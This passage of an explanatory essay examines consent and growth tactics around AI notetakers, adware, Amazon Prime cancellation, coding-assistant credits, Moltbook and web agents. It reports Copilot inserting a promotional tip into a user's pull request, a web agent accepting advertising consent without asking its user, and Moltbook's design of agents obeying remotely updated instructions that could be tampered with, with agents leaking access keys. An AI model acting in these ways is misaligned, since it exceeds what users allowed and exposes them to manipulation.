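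A recipient who expects the notes may not expect a sign-up page. A company that withholds part of the notes until the recipient creates an account is using them to recruit users. A European regulator could reasonably accept that the company needs the recipient's address to deliver the notes, but not that it needs the address to gain a new user.

A German case shows that an email's useful content does not excuse the advertising in it. In December 2015 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that automatic emails confirming receipt of a person's message were unlawful if they also contained advertising and the recipient had expressly objected to it (Straub, *Verletzung des Allgemeinen Persönlichkeitsrechts bei E-Mail-Werbung*, 2016). A colleague who had told a notetaker company to stop sending advertisements could make the same argument about the next summary with a sign-up link. The ruling doesn't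 cover recipients who never objected, although Germany's general rule requires consent before the first advertisement.

The employer may also be responsible. The Belgian authority accepted that a member inviting friends to Twoo could rely on the exemption for personal activities, but the GDPR limits that exemption to activities with no professional or commercial connection. An employee sending notes of a work meeting is unlikely to qualify, so an employer that tells staff to use a notetaker would have its own reasons to check where the summaries go.

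In California, the result would depend more on what Maria saw during set-up. If she saw a clear notice that the notetaker would email every invitee after every meeting, and she could decline, Koh's reasoning suggests that she agreed. If she thought she was getting notes from a single call, the later emails look more like LinkedIn's reminders, and she could complain that the notetaker company had used her name to advertise itself. The colleagues who received the emails could not make that claim, because it belongs to the person whose name the company used.

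A notetaker's maker would also find it harder than LinkedIn did to present the user as the author. LinkedIn's reminders contained a few standard sentences around a member's name, and Koh still thought LinkedIn might have been responsible for them. A notetaker writes the whole summary. Its maker could argue that the ideas came from the people in the meeting, but those people did not choose the wording, the recipients or the sign-up link.

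The Belgian reasoning that Twoo's members could not consent for the people in their address books also implies that Maria cannot consent for the people her notetaker records. A company that uses their words for its own purposes, such as training AI models, would need a legal basis that covers those people. Otter's instruction to account holders to "please make sure" they have permission would not be enough if nobody had asked for it. However, the decision is about email addresses, so a regulator would still have to consider what a particular notetaker records, who decides how to use the recordings and how long the company keeps them.

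A notetaker could adapt the compare-and-forget procedure to meetings. After a call, it would check which invitees already had accounts and had agreed to receive reports. It would send the report to those people, delete the other addresses and give the account holder a link to forward. Maria could still share the notes with everyone in a few seconds, but the other invitees would get the link from her instead of an email from the notetaker.

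## Zango to Amazon Prime: software that is easy to get and hard to leave

Limits on recruiting messages reduce the number of people a product reaches, but they don't help someone who already has it and wants to get rid of it. The FTC addressed that problem in a 2006 case against Zango, a company whose adware monitored what people did online and used this to choose pop-up ads to show them. The FTC counted more than 70 million installations on American computers and more than 6.9 billion pop-ups, or roughly 100 for each installation.

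### How Zango arrived and stayed

Zango relied on affiliates to distribute its adware, and they often recruited other distributors. These distributors bundled the adware with free screensavers, games and file-sharing programs. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2006), some websites and installation windows did not mention the adware. Others put the information behind inconspicuous links or deep in the terms and conditions. Some distributors used security flaws in web browsers to install the adware without asking.

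People who worked out that adware was causing the pop-ups had trouble removing it. The FTC alleged that Zango gave its files names resembling those of core system software and listed the adware under confusing names in the Windows menu for removing programs. To uninstall it, people had to go online and download more software from Zango. Some of the uninstall tools left the adware in place, and Zango installed code that could secretly put it back.

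The FTC called the hidden bundling deceptive. It also treated the failure to give people a reasonable way to find and remove the adware as an unfair practice "in and of itself". On that view, Zango could have broken the law even if every distributor had properly asked for consent. The adware was free, so the FTC counted the time and money people spent removing it as the harm.

Zango settled for $3 million, or about four cents per installation. The order's other terms were more demanding. Before installing anything, Zango had to get *express consent*, which meant disclosing the important terms separately from the license agreement and having the person agree by clicking a button or doing something similar. It also had to provide a working uninstall method and stop contacting any computer that had received the adware before January 1, 2006, so it could not keep the audience it had gained under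 its old methods.

InternetNews' *Zango Settles FTC Adware Charges* reports that Zango said it had retired its earlier products and had given people a plain-language notice for the previous ten months. Even if that was accurate, these changes did not help people who already had the older adware.

None of the complaints about AI notetakers describes anything as bad as software that secretly reinstalls itself. But Otter depends on its account holders to get other people's permission, much as Zango depended on its distributors, although the account holders are customers. The FTC alleged that Zango knew, or should have known, that its distributors often failed to get consent, and the order required Zango to monitor them.

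### Six clicks to leave Amazon Prime

Amazon Prime is a paid membership that includes faster delivery and streaming video. In June 2023, when it cost $14.99 a month or $139 a year, the FTC sued Amazon for enrolling people without their knowledge and then obstructing their attempts to leave. People could join with one or two clicks, often while paying for something else. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief, and Other Equitable Relief* (2023) describes the way out, which Amazon called "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the Trojan War. From 2016 until about April 2023, a customer using a computer had to do the following:

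1. Open the account menu and select "Prime Membership", the eleventh link in the third column.
2. Press "Manage Membership".
3. Press "End Membership", which opened the cancellation process but did not end the membership.
4. On a page about the benefits the customer had used, press "Continue to Cancel".
5. On a page offering other payment plans and discounts, press "Continue to Cancel" again.
6. On a page with five choices, press the last one, "End Now".

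Other buttons and links on these pages took customers out of the cancellation process without ending their membership. Canceling on a phone took at least eight clicks over eight pages. Customers who had joined through a Fire TV device could not cancel on it. Amazon also limited online refunds to one monthly charge, so a person who discovered several months of unwanted payments could not recover them all online.

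The FTC counted 15 options in the Prime cancellation process, and a few of them were useful. Amazon let customers stay until the end of the month they had paid for, which some might prefer. Showing people a cheaper plan is also reasonable, and the ACCC complained partly that Microsoft showed its cheaper plan too late. But customers who had already decided to leave Prime had to get past every offer before they could cancel.

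Cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced the process, according to internal documents obtained by Insider and described in Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime*. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed, and some people who stayed may have been glad of a discount. Still, the cookie experiments would lead us to expect a drop.

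The trial began on September 22, 2025, and Amazon settled that week for $2.5 billion, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). The settlement included a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion for refunds. The FTC estimated that unwanted enrollment or delayed cancellation had affected 35 million people, which makes the average refund about $43, or nearly three monthly payments. The settlement equaled about five weeks of Prime fees, based on the $25 billion a year in the FTC's complaint.

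Eight days before the settlement, a judge ruled for the FTC on some of the alleged violations. Amazon said that it and its executives "have always followed the law" (Smith, 2025, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements*).

Amazon agreed to give customers a clear button for declining Prime, and can no longer label it "No, I don't want Free Shipping". Before people enroll, it must tell them the price, the dates of the charges, whether the membership renews and how to cancel. Customers must be able to cancel easily, by the same method they used to join. An independent supervisor will check the refunds, but the FTC's announcement doesn't give that supervisor any role in checking the new screens.

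The same-method requirement would help people who get a notetaker account by accident. Someone who joined by following a link in a meeting email could leave through a link in the next email, instead of working through Read AI's settings and Microsoft's list of connected apps.

### The click-to-cancel rule

The FTC could seek a civil penalty from Amazon because of the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), which Congress passed in 2010. ROSCA governs *negative options*, offers in which the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to pay. One example is a free trial that becomes a paid subscription unless the customer cancels. ROSCA requires online sellers who make these offers to disclose the terms before taking billing details, get the customer's express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

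Congress did not spell out what counts as simple. The FTC had written its own Negative Option Rule in 1973 for product-of-the-month clubs, but its staff estimated in 2024 that only 25 sellers were subject to it. In October 2024 the FTC expanded the rule to almost all negative options, whether sold online, by phone or in person. Cancelling would have to be at least as easy as signing up, so people called it the "click-to-cancel" rule.

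On July 8, 2025, six days before companies had to comply with the full rule, the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit annulled it on procedural grounds. The FTC must publish a preliminary analysis of costs, benefits and alternatives when a rule change will affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. It had skipped this step because its first estimate was below the threshold. An FTC administrative law judge had found that estimate "clearly unrealistically low", according to Manatt's *Eighth Circuit Vacates the FTC's Recently Amended Negative Option Rule*. The court objected to the missing analysis, so the FTC could adopt similar requirements if it followed the procedure.

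The idea has had support from both parties, though not consistently. The two Republican commissioners voted against the rule in 2024, but the FTC defended all of it in court after Republicans took control, as Covington's *Eighth Circuit Vacates FTC Negative Option Rule* (2025) explains.

In March 2026 the FTC began a new rulemaking on negative options. Its notice, *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026), reports that complaints about negative options rose from at least 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 a day in 2025. Publicity about the Amazon case and the rule may explain part of the increase. The public had until April 13 to comment. The FTC may now propose a new rule, propose specific amendments or do nothing, according to Covington's *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026). ZwillGen's *FTC Reopens Negative Option Rulemaking*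 (2026) says an amended rule is probably years away. No replacement was in force by early December 2026.

Meanwhile, the FTC has continued to sue companies under ROSCA. On October 2, 2026, it joined Utah and Nevada in suing a contact lens retailer, partly for failing to explain how customers could cancel automatic refills, according to the law firm newsletter *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)*. A New York City rule that took effect on October 1 requires companies to make subscriptions as easy to cancel as to start, according to *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026).

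### Europe's rules on refusing and leaving

The European Union applied the same principle to personal data years earlier. Under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, people can withdraw their consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. The GDPR also requires consent to be specific and given through a clear act. Consent that meets all these conditions is *affirmative consent*.

If a notetaker company relied on consent to record a European meeting, a participant who agreed by pressing a button would need an equally easy way to withdraw that consent. A form that took several days to process would not meet that standard. Withdrawing consent doesn't make the earlier recording unlawful, and the participant may have to ask the company separately to delete it.

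In January 2022 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, announced a €150 million fine for Google because visitors to google.fr and YouTube could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them all. It gave Google three months to fix this, with a further penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay. The CNIL acted under French rules on cookies, which use the GDPR's standard of consent, and the case concerned refusing consent rather than withdrawing it. Google's design was nearly the same as the one that Nouwens and colleagues tested and found to have a measurable effect.

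Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The European Commission may issue guidelines on particular practices, including making a service harder to leave than to join. The ban is narrower than it sounds, because it does not apply to practices that the GDPR or the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices already covers.

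The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with dark patterns, addictive design and difficult cancellations. It scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states must agree on a text before the act becomes law.

### Where the protection stops at work

Maria signed up for her notetaker with a work account, paid nothing and used it to do her job. Each of these facts makes a different law harder to apply to her case.

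| Law | Does it protect people at work? | Does it cover a free account? | Main gap for a notetaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU consumer law | No | Often | Maria is acting for her job |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Yes | Yes | It covers only online platforms |
| GDPR, Article 7(3) | Yes | Yes | The company may not be relying on consent |
| FTC Act | To some extent | Yes | The FTC must show deception or substantial injury |
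| ROSCA | Unclear | Only if it leads to a charge | Many accounts never involve a payment |

EU consumer law defines a consumer as a person acting outside their trade, business or profession. If Maria opened the account at home to transcribe her own voice memos, she would qualify. If she opened it to get notes from a client call, she probably would not, even though she saw the same screens. The Digital Fairness Act would keep this gap if it used the same definition.

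Article 25 of the Digital Services Act avoids that problem because it protects companies as well as individuals. But it applies only to online platforms, which the act defines as services that store information for their users and make it available to the public. LinkedIn fits this definition. A notetaker that sends a summary to the people on an invitation probably does not, since it shares the summary with a limited group. The act also exempts most small companies from Article 25, so it would not apply to many start-ups even if they ran platforms.

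The GDPR protects people at work as fully as it does at home, including people who don't use the software. Its weakness is that the right to withdraw consent under Article 7(3) applies only when a company relies on consent, and companies can use other legal grounds. Employers often have to, because European regulators doubt that workers can freely refuse their employer's request, so workers lose the simple right to withdraw. If an employer relies on its legitimate interest in keeping records of meetings, a worker can object, but the employer may continue if it has compelling reasons.

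In the United States, the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, and the FTC has long treated small businesses as consumers. A federal court in Illinois accepted this in *FTC v. IFC Credit* (2008), when it let the agency pursue a case on behalf of small businesses and nonprofits that had leased telecommunications equipment. The click-to-cancel rule, which the Eighth Circuit struck down in full, would have removed most of the remaining doubt for subscriptions. The FTC said in its guidance that the rule covered sales to businesses as well as individuals.

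Unfairness would be harder to prove when the customer is a large employer than when it is a small one. The FTC must show that a practice causes substantial injury that people could not reasonably have avoided, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury. A notetaker company could reply that a university with an IT department can block its product, as Oxford did. That argument is much weaker for a charity with ten staff and nobody in charge of software. If the FTC alleged deception instead, as it did over Google Buzz, it would not have to show that the injury was unavoidable, but it would need to identify something misleading in what the company told people.

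Whether users were charged matters less under the FTC Act than under ROSCA. Zango's users paid nothing either, and the FTC still counted the time they spent removing the adware as an injury. UT Dallas's staff could cite the time they spent removing Read AI. Whether that injury is substantial would depend on how many people had to remove it and how long it took. ROSCA applies when a seller charges someone or tries to. Read AI's free trial doesn't require a saved payment method, so ROSCA wouldn't apply until the user bought a plan.

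This difference largely determines how much a company risks. A ROSCA violation can bring civil penalties, like the $1 billion from Amazon. A first violation of the FTC Act's general ban usually cannot, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ended the FTC's most common way of recovering money in such cases. Against a free notetaker, the FTC might get an order like Zango's, requiring express consent and a working way to remove the product, but the company would probably keep most of what it had earned from the growth.

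The FTC Act may protect the people in Maria's meetings even though they are not customers. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court upheld a ruling against a website that let users create checks without properly verifying that they controlled the bank accounts. Many victims had never used the site and learned of it only after someone had drawn a check on their account. They were in much the same position as the doctors in Ontario who learned from an email that a notetaker had recorded them. But Neovi's victims lost money, at least until their banks repaid them. The FTC would have to persuade a court that an unwanted recording is also a substantial injury.

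## Coding assistants and Moltbook: agents that advertise or sign up by themselves

Programmers can also come across an AI product they never signed up for in a colleague's code, because some coding assistants add their names to their work. The name stays in the project's history, where everyone who later works on the code can see it. No email goes out, and seeing the name doesn't open an account.

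### A co-author called Claude

Programmers usually save changes to their code as *commits*, each with a message and an author's name. They then propose the changes in a *pull request*, which colleagues review before the code becomes part of the project.

Anthropic documents two defaults for its coding agent, Claude Code. When Claude Code makes a commit, it adds a line naming the model, for example Claude Sonnet 5, as co-author. When it writes a pull request, it adds "Generated with Claude Code" and a link to the product's website.

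Users can turn both off by setting "attribution" to "false" in a settings file. Versions before 2.1.281 reject that value and ignore the whole file, so someone trying to remove the credit could lose other settings. On those versions, users have to replace each piece of text with a blank. An organization can also set the wording for all its programmers, so administrators have more control over the credit than over a notetaker connected to a personal calendar.

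VelvetShark explains in *TIL*, a developer's guide to these settings, that the change affects only new commits. Earlier commits keep the line, and GitHub, where many programmers share code, also lists Claude among the project's contributors.

A user of Cursor, another coding tool, complained about the same practice in a post on Cursor's forum titled *Co-author added without consent and can't be turned off!?* The user threatened to move to Claude Code, which adds a similar line by default. Someone replied that there was a switch for this in Cursor's settings.

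### Copilot's tips in other people's pull requests

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, went further with its own assistant, Copilot. In March 2026, a teammate of the developer Zach Manson asked Copilot to fix a typo in a pull request. Copilot fixed it, then added a tip to the description about starting Copilot tasks from Raycast, a productivity app. Manson published a screenshot on March 30. According to heise's *Advertisement or tip?*, a search found the same tip in about 11,000 pull requests, and tips of all kinds in 1.5 million.

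Neither figure measures how many people had a tip added to their own writing. Copilot could edit a person's existing pull request only after a change GitHub announced on March 24 (Parmar, 2026), so Copilot had probably created most of the 1.5 million pull requests itself.

A user called pavo-etc, apparently Manson, posted the story on the forum Hacker News as *Copilot edited an ad into my PR*. Some commenters suspected Raycast of placing the tip, but a Raycast employee replied that the company hadn't known about it. The link led to GitHub's instructions for using Copilot with Raycast, so GitHub was promoting its own product.

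GitHub quickly removed the tips, but its staff gave different explanations for them. Tim Rogers of the Copilot team wrote that they were meant to teach developers new ways to use the agent, and called them "the wrong judgement call". Martin Woodward, GitHub's vice president of developer relations, wrote on X that the tips had been acceptable in Copilot's own pull requests but became "icky" when Copilot could edit anyone's. Woodward then blamed a "programming logic issue" in a statement to the press and said GitHub had no plans for advertisements, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft denies injecting ads into GitHub pull requests* (2026).

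A bug could explain how the tip reached Manson's pull request, but GitHub added the tips in Copilot's own pull requests on purpose, and Rogers's apology covered those too. Someone who asks Copilot to create a pull request has at least chosen to use Copilot, but the colleagues who review it may not have. Manson had a further reason to object, because the tip appeared in Manson's own pull request, much as LinkedIn's reminders went out in its members' names.

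### Disclosure or advertising?

Reviewers learned nothing about the code from the Raycast tip, so GitHub couldn't defend it as disclosure. Co-author lines are harder to judge. Pavo-etc, who had complained about the tip, called them a "net positive" because they show when a language model was involved. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Orosz (2026) described them as "effectively free advertising" for Claude Code and Copilot.

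Both descriptions are reasonable, but they apply to different parts of the credit. The model's name gives a reviewer some information about how the code was written. The link in the pull request leads to a place to get Claude Code, which nobody needs to know to check a change. Anthropic could remove the link without disclosing any less.

Developers can disclose that AI wrote their code without using the company's wording. *Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software* (Tietze, 2025) gives settings that name Claude Code as the author of its commits, rather than a co-author, and turn off the built-in credit. This discloses the AI's role more fully, without linking to the product.

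The default line also doesn't reliably show who wrote the code, because it names the model in use when Claude Code makes the commit. One Hacker News commenter complained that Claude Code would try to add the credit line even to code that a person had written alone. A programmer can also have Claude write the code and then make the commit by hand, without crediting Claude.

A programmer may not want a company's name in their work, while the reviewer wants to know whether AI wrote it. If the programmer turns the credit off, the reviewer loses that information. Crediting the tool by default is easier to defend than auto-join, because other people learn about the tool when the user might not tell them.

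The credit may still help a product spread, since Murphy-Hill et al. linked trying a coding agent to having colleagues who use one. But a reviewer who sees Claude's name still has to decide to install Claude Code. The name can also put people off. Another Hacker News commenter reported dismissing whole projects as "slop" after seeing Claude credited as co-author on most of the commits.

### How an agent joins Moltbook

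Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that Matt Schlicht launched in late January 2026. Its first instructions were for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people use through their messaging apps. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, describes the sign-up process, and Playbooks, a directory of instructions for agents, has a copy of the file that agents read. The process works like this:

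1. The owner sends the agent a web address and tells it to follow the instructions there.
2. The agent reads the file and registers with a name and a description of what it does.
3. Moltbook gives the agent a key for using the site, a claim link and a verification code.
4. The agent sends the claim link to its owner.
5. The owner posts a verification message on X, which activates the agent.

The agent fills in the form, but a person starts the process and has to finish it. DW quotes the economist Alex Imas as saying that people tell the agents to join but don't necessarily tell them what to post.

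The file also tells the agent to return to Moltbook at least four hours after each visit, download a second file and follow its instructions. The owner may have read neither file, and even an owner who reads both can't know what the second will contain next week, because Moltbook can change it without asking again. Willison warned that owners were relying on Moltbook's operator never to abuse this arrangement and on nobody else breaking into the site.

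On January 31, the day after Willison posted his warning, the security company Wiz told Moltbook that its database was open to outsiders. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that anyone could edit any post, and so could have planted instructions for the agents that read it. Wiz also found OpenAI access keys in the agents' private messages. Owners who let their agents join Moltbook had not necessarily agreed to let them share such keys.

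When owners post on X to confirm that an agent is theirs, they also advertise Moltbook to other people, some of whom may have agents of their own. Unlike the emails from Maria's notetaker, this post is deliberate, but the owner can't activate the agent without it.

Moltbook has a legitimate reason to check who owns each agent, since a public post on X links the agent to an account that others can inspect. A private sign-in through X could make the same link without announcing it to the owner's followers. A later version of the instructions on ClawHub, a site for sharing OpenClaw add-ons, tells owners to verify an email address first, but they still have to post on X.

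### How many agents, and how many people?

Moltbook's home page showed 32,912 agents when Willison described it on January 30. The table compares the much larger totals in Wiz's report and in *Meta just snapped up Moltbook, the ‘Reddit for AI’* (Tom's Guide, 2026).

| Source | Registered agents | Sign of human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Wiz, about February 1 | 1.5 million | About 17,000 human owners |
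| Tom's Guide, March | 2.8 million | Just under 200,000 agents that their owners had verified on X |

Wiz's figures average about 88 agents per owner, but a typical owner may have had fewer. Moltbook set no limit on how fast anyone could register agents, so one person with a simple program could create millions. Gal Nagli, a Wiz researcher, said he had told his agent to register a million users, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026). If Wiz's total included those, the remaining half a million agents would average about 29 per owner.

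Moltbook's total is also higher because agents register before their owners confirm anything, so it can include agents that nobody ever claimed. In March, owners had verified only about 7% of the agents on the site.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found about 185,000 active agents on Moltbook, close to the number that owners had verified. The active agents and the verified agents may not be the same ones, and some of the active "agents" may have been people. Wiz found that anyone could post as an agent with a short command, and Moltbook had no way to tell agents from people.

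On March 10, Meta agreed to buy Moltbook, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). The Decoder quotes Meta's Vishal Shah praising Moltbook for creating a registry of agents "verified and tethered to human owners". That description fits the 200,000 much better than the 2.8 million. The owner's post confirms who claims a verified agent, but it doesn't show that the owner approved what the agent later did.

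### When a website asks the agent

Moltbook's instructions at least send an agent back to its owner before the account becomes active. An agent that shops or signs up for services elsewhere may have to deal with pre-ticked boxes and hidden "decline" buttons without checking with its owner.

*Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents that use a language model to operate a web browser. The researchers built four websites: a shop, a streaming service, a news site and a health portal. They added 14 dark patterns that they could switch on and off, and gave the agents ordinary tasks, such as buying the best-reviewed water bottle. In one test, the shop added a warranty to the cart, and an agent fell for the dark pattern if it paid for it. Software recorded each click, so the researchers could check what the agents did.

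When one dark pattern was present, the agents fell for it 41% of the time on average. Detailed instructions for avoiding a particular pattern worked best, but they reduced susceptibility by only about 32% on average. To write such instructions, a real owner would also have to know in advance which pattern the agent would encounter.

The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken, so 41% is not an estimate for the agents people use now. Newer agents are not necessarily safer, because the agents that were best at completing tasks were also the most vulnerable. This may be partly because an agent has to reach the checkout before it can buy the warranty.

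Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) offer another reason in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. They asked agents to record their reasoning for each action, and found that agents often missed the manipulation, or noticed it but put finishing the task first. In one case, an agent running on GPT-4o had to subscribe to a content creator. It wrongly concluded that it also had to accept personalized advertising, and ticked the box without asking its user.

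The user in that example had asked for a subscription, so the agent's click is good evidence that they wanted one. But they never saw the question about using their data for advertising, so the click is poor evidence that they wanted that too. The website's records might not distinguish between the two. By the standard of affirmative consent, the user had agreed only to the subscription.

Tang and colleagues found that human supervision of agents led to fewer successful manipulations, but supervisors could focus too narrowly on what the agent was doing and miss other parts of the screen. Close supervision also removes much of the reason for using an agent.

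A notetaker could spread faster if agents read the emails it sends. Suppose one of Maria's colleagues tells an agent to find out what the team decided on Tuesday. The agent follows the link in the notetaker's email, opens an account with the colleague's work login and grants calendar access because the set-up screen prompts it to. The colleague gets the answer, and the notetaker starts joining the colleague's meetings.

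In the earlier invented example, each notetaker reached 60 new people over ten weeks, and 2% of them became spreading users. If a tenth of those people have agents handling their email, and 20% of this group become spreading users because their agents complete the set-up, the overall share rises from 2% to 3.8%. That raises R from 1.2 to about 2.3. If the notetaker takes off, it eventually reaches about 86% of the company instead of 31%, even though people are no more interested in having one.

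## Rules for agents that recruit new users

An agent that accepts advertising for its owner, or a notetaker that joins a meeting because of an old calendar permission, relies on consent that somebody gave for something else. *Yes* (Im, Dimond and colleagues, 2021) sets out what consent requires before anyone acts on it. The paper takes affirmative consent, an idea from feminist efforts to prevent sexual assault, and applies it to social media. An earlier campaign, "No Means No", had left women responsible for refusing, which critics said was often hard to do. Under affirmative consent, the person who wants something has to ask, and the answer is no until the other person says yes.

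Most notetakers work the other way round, because the recording goes on unless somebody objects.

### Five conditions and a legal duty

Im and colleagues give five conditions for consent. The last column applies them to notetakers, which the researchers did not discuss.

| Condition | Meaning | What it would ask of a notetaker |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | The person agrees freely and wants the thing to happen | Nobody has to accept recording in order to attend |
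| Informed | The person first gets correct information in a usable form | Notice comes before the first recorded word |
| Revertible | The person can withdraw at any time | People can stop a recording midway, and disconnecting a calendar ends the access |
| Specific | A yes to one action is not a yes to the next | Joining, sharing and opening an account are separate choices |
| Unburdensome | Refusing doesn't cost so much that people give in | Stopping a recording takes one easy step |

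Im and colleagues' first condition is that agreement be enthusiastic. Taken literally, this would rule out much of office life, since few people are enthusiastic about a budget meeting, whether or not it is recorded. A more practical test at work is whether a person could say no without losing anything.

European law already has a version of the default no. Under Article 25 of the GDPR, whoever decides why and how to use personal data must choose default settings that use only the data each purpose requires. This duty, called *data protection by default*, covers how much data an organization collects, how it uses the data, how long it keeps them and who can see them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance on the GDPR, adds that an organization using another company's software should switch off functions that have no legal basis or don't fit its purpose. A European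 employer that gives staff a notetaker therefore can't justify letting it join meetings automatically just because that setting was on by default.

The weakness of Article 25 is that the organization also chooses the purpose of the processing. If an employer says it wants a transcript of every meeting, auto-join starts to look necessary. The EDPB limits this argument by saying that a need for some data doesn't justify every kind or frequency of processing, but an employer still has plenty of room to argue that auto-join is necessary.

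Article 25 also forbids making personal data available to an indefinite number of people without "the individual's intervention". The EDPB interprets "the individual" as the person the data describe, so Maria's click should not be enough to put her client's words on the open internet. An email to 65 invitees, like the one in Ontario, would not break this ban, because 65 is a definite number. A European regulator would have to ask whether all 65 needed the notes.

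### Six rules and how to check them

These rules follow from the five conditions and Article 25. An outsider could check most of them with a few test accounts, without the company's help.

| Rule | Whom it protects | Main cost | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing a summary never creates an account | Non-users | The company gets fewer sign-ups | Open a report from a new address, request a password reset and see whether one arrives |
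| The account holder chooses which meetings to record and who gets the notes | Account holders, hosts and non-users | More clicks and some missed recordings | Connect a calendar with ten test meetings, choose one and count how many the notetaker joins |
| Everyone gets notice before recording starts, and anyone can stop it | People in the meeting | One person can deprive the others of notes | Join without an account, compare the time of the notice with the first transcribed word, then press stop |
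| Disconnecting ends calendar access and offers deletion | Account holders and the people on their invitations | Someone in a hurry may delete useful notes | Disconnect, schedule another meeting and see whether the notetaker comes |
| A work account needs the administrator's approval before it handles other people's data | The organization | Useful tools arrive later | Sign up from a test organization that has approved nothing |
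| A non-user gets at most one invitation to sign up, clearly labeled | Non-users | The product spreads more slowly | Put new addresses on several account holders' invitations and count the messages |

The rule about viewing summaries also helps when a colleague's agent reads the email, because the agent could find out what the team decided on Tuesday without opening an account. An emailed code would be enough to check that the reader was on the invitation.

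Maria could tire of choosing meetings one at a time. If she has 20 a week, she will soon click through the question as quickly as she clicked through set-up. For a recurring meeting, she could approve the whole series, and that approval would expire after three months or when someone new is invited. Im and colleagues suggest similar periodic checks for social platforms. Maria's approval would mean only that she wants notes, and the other participants would still get notice each time.

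This rule would probably have prevented the Ontario recording, because the physician would have had to pick out a meeting of his former colleagues. Administrator approval would not have helped, since he used a personal calendar. Advance notice would have given the doctors a chance to object, but none of the six rules gives a say to the patients, who weren't there. A host can protect them only by keeping notetakers out of such discussions. UNC Charlotte's *How do I prevent AI bots such as Otter.ai and Read.ai* tells staff not to use bots when the subject is sensitive.

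The rule that anyone can stop a recording is the most open to abuse. A manager could use it to stop the recording of a disciplinary meeting when the employee wants a record. A colleague who can't hear well might lose a transcript because someone else dislikes AI. The rule needs exceptions, such as transcripts for disabled workers, that the employer agrees to beforehand and announces to everyone. Live captions could also continue after an objection if nobody saves them.

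The stop button should not reveal who pressed it. Im and colleagues argue that people should be able to keep such choices private, and a junior employee is more likely to object if the manager can't tell who objected. This offers little privacy in a meeting of three people.

A tester can check from outside that a notetaker has stopped joining meetings after a user disconnects it, but only an auditor with access to the company's servers can confirm that the company has erased old transcripts. The GDPR requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. By that standard, a company that lets users connect a calendar in two clicks should not make them file a support request to disconnect it.

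A cap on invitations would matter most among people who meet often, because repeated emails may eventually persuade colleagues who ignored the first. But a company can enforce a cap across all its account holders only if it keeps a record of whom it has invited, and the Belgian authority objected to Twoo keeping non-users' addresses. Storing a scrambled code instead of each address would reduce the risk without removing it. It would be simpler to send the notes without an invitation and let interested readers find the sign-up page themselves. Either way, the email should say that software sent it and that the recipient doesn't need an account.

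### Why a worker's yes may not be free

In its guidelines on consent, the EDPB considers employees unlikely to be able to refuse their employer's request for consent without fearing or suffering harm, because they depend on the employer. It therefore accepts their consent only in exceptional circumstances, when they will suffer no harm whether or not they agree.

Its example is a film crew working in part of an office. The employer asks everyone who sits there for permission to film them, and gives those who refuse an equivalent desk elsewhere until the crew has finished, so that they can refuse and still have somewhere to work. The equivalent for a meeting might be a colleague taking notes by hand whenever somebody declines to be recorded. Telling that person to skip the meeting and read the summary later would not be equivalent, because they would lose the chance to speak.

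The Article 29 Working Party, the EU advisory body that preceded the European Data Protection Board, said in 2017 that employees generally don't consent just by leaving default settings unchanged. By that standard, an administrator can't treat a worker's failure to turn off a notetaker as consent to it.

Some researchers set a lower bar for consent. Oh, Hiraki and colleagues (2026), in *Jarvis*, built an AI agent that joins a Zoom meeting and follows the conversation alongside a document the group has shared. If someone misstates a fact from the document and nobody corrects it, Jarvis does so aloud. It has its own name and video tile, so it is never a hidden listener. The researchers follow what they call the norm for AI notetakers: the agent is announced, and "joining the meeting is how a participant consents."

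This view is reasonable for an optional talk, where someone who reads a clear notice and comes anyway has probably accepted the agent. But suppose Maria's manager brings Jarvis to a weekly team meeting that she has to attend. The notice meets one of the five conditions, because it informs her. Her joining doesn't show that she agrees, since she would have joined anyway. To refuse, she would have to miss the meeting or ask her manager to remove a tool the manager chose, so her consent is neither voluntary nor unburdensome. It also isn't specific, because the same click lets her attend and supposedly permits the agent to listen.

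Spain's data protection agency has rejected this kind of implied consent, according to Covington's *Spain's Supervisory Authority Issues New Guidance on AI‑Based Voice Transcription* (2026). The agency says that consent must cover a particular session and expire when that session ends, and that a general notice equating joining with consent is not enough. The German law firm SKW Schwarz goes further and argues that even clicking "agree" on a pop-up and staying in the meeting is not informed consent.

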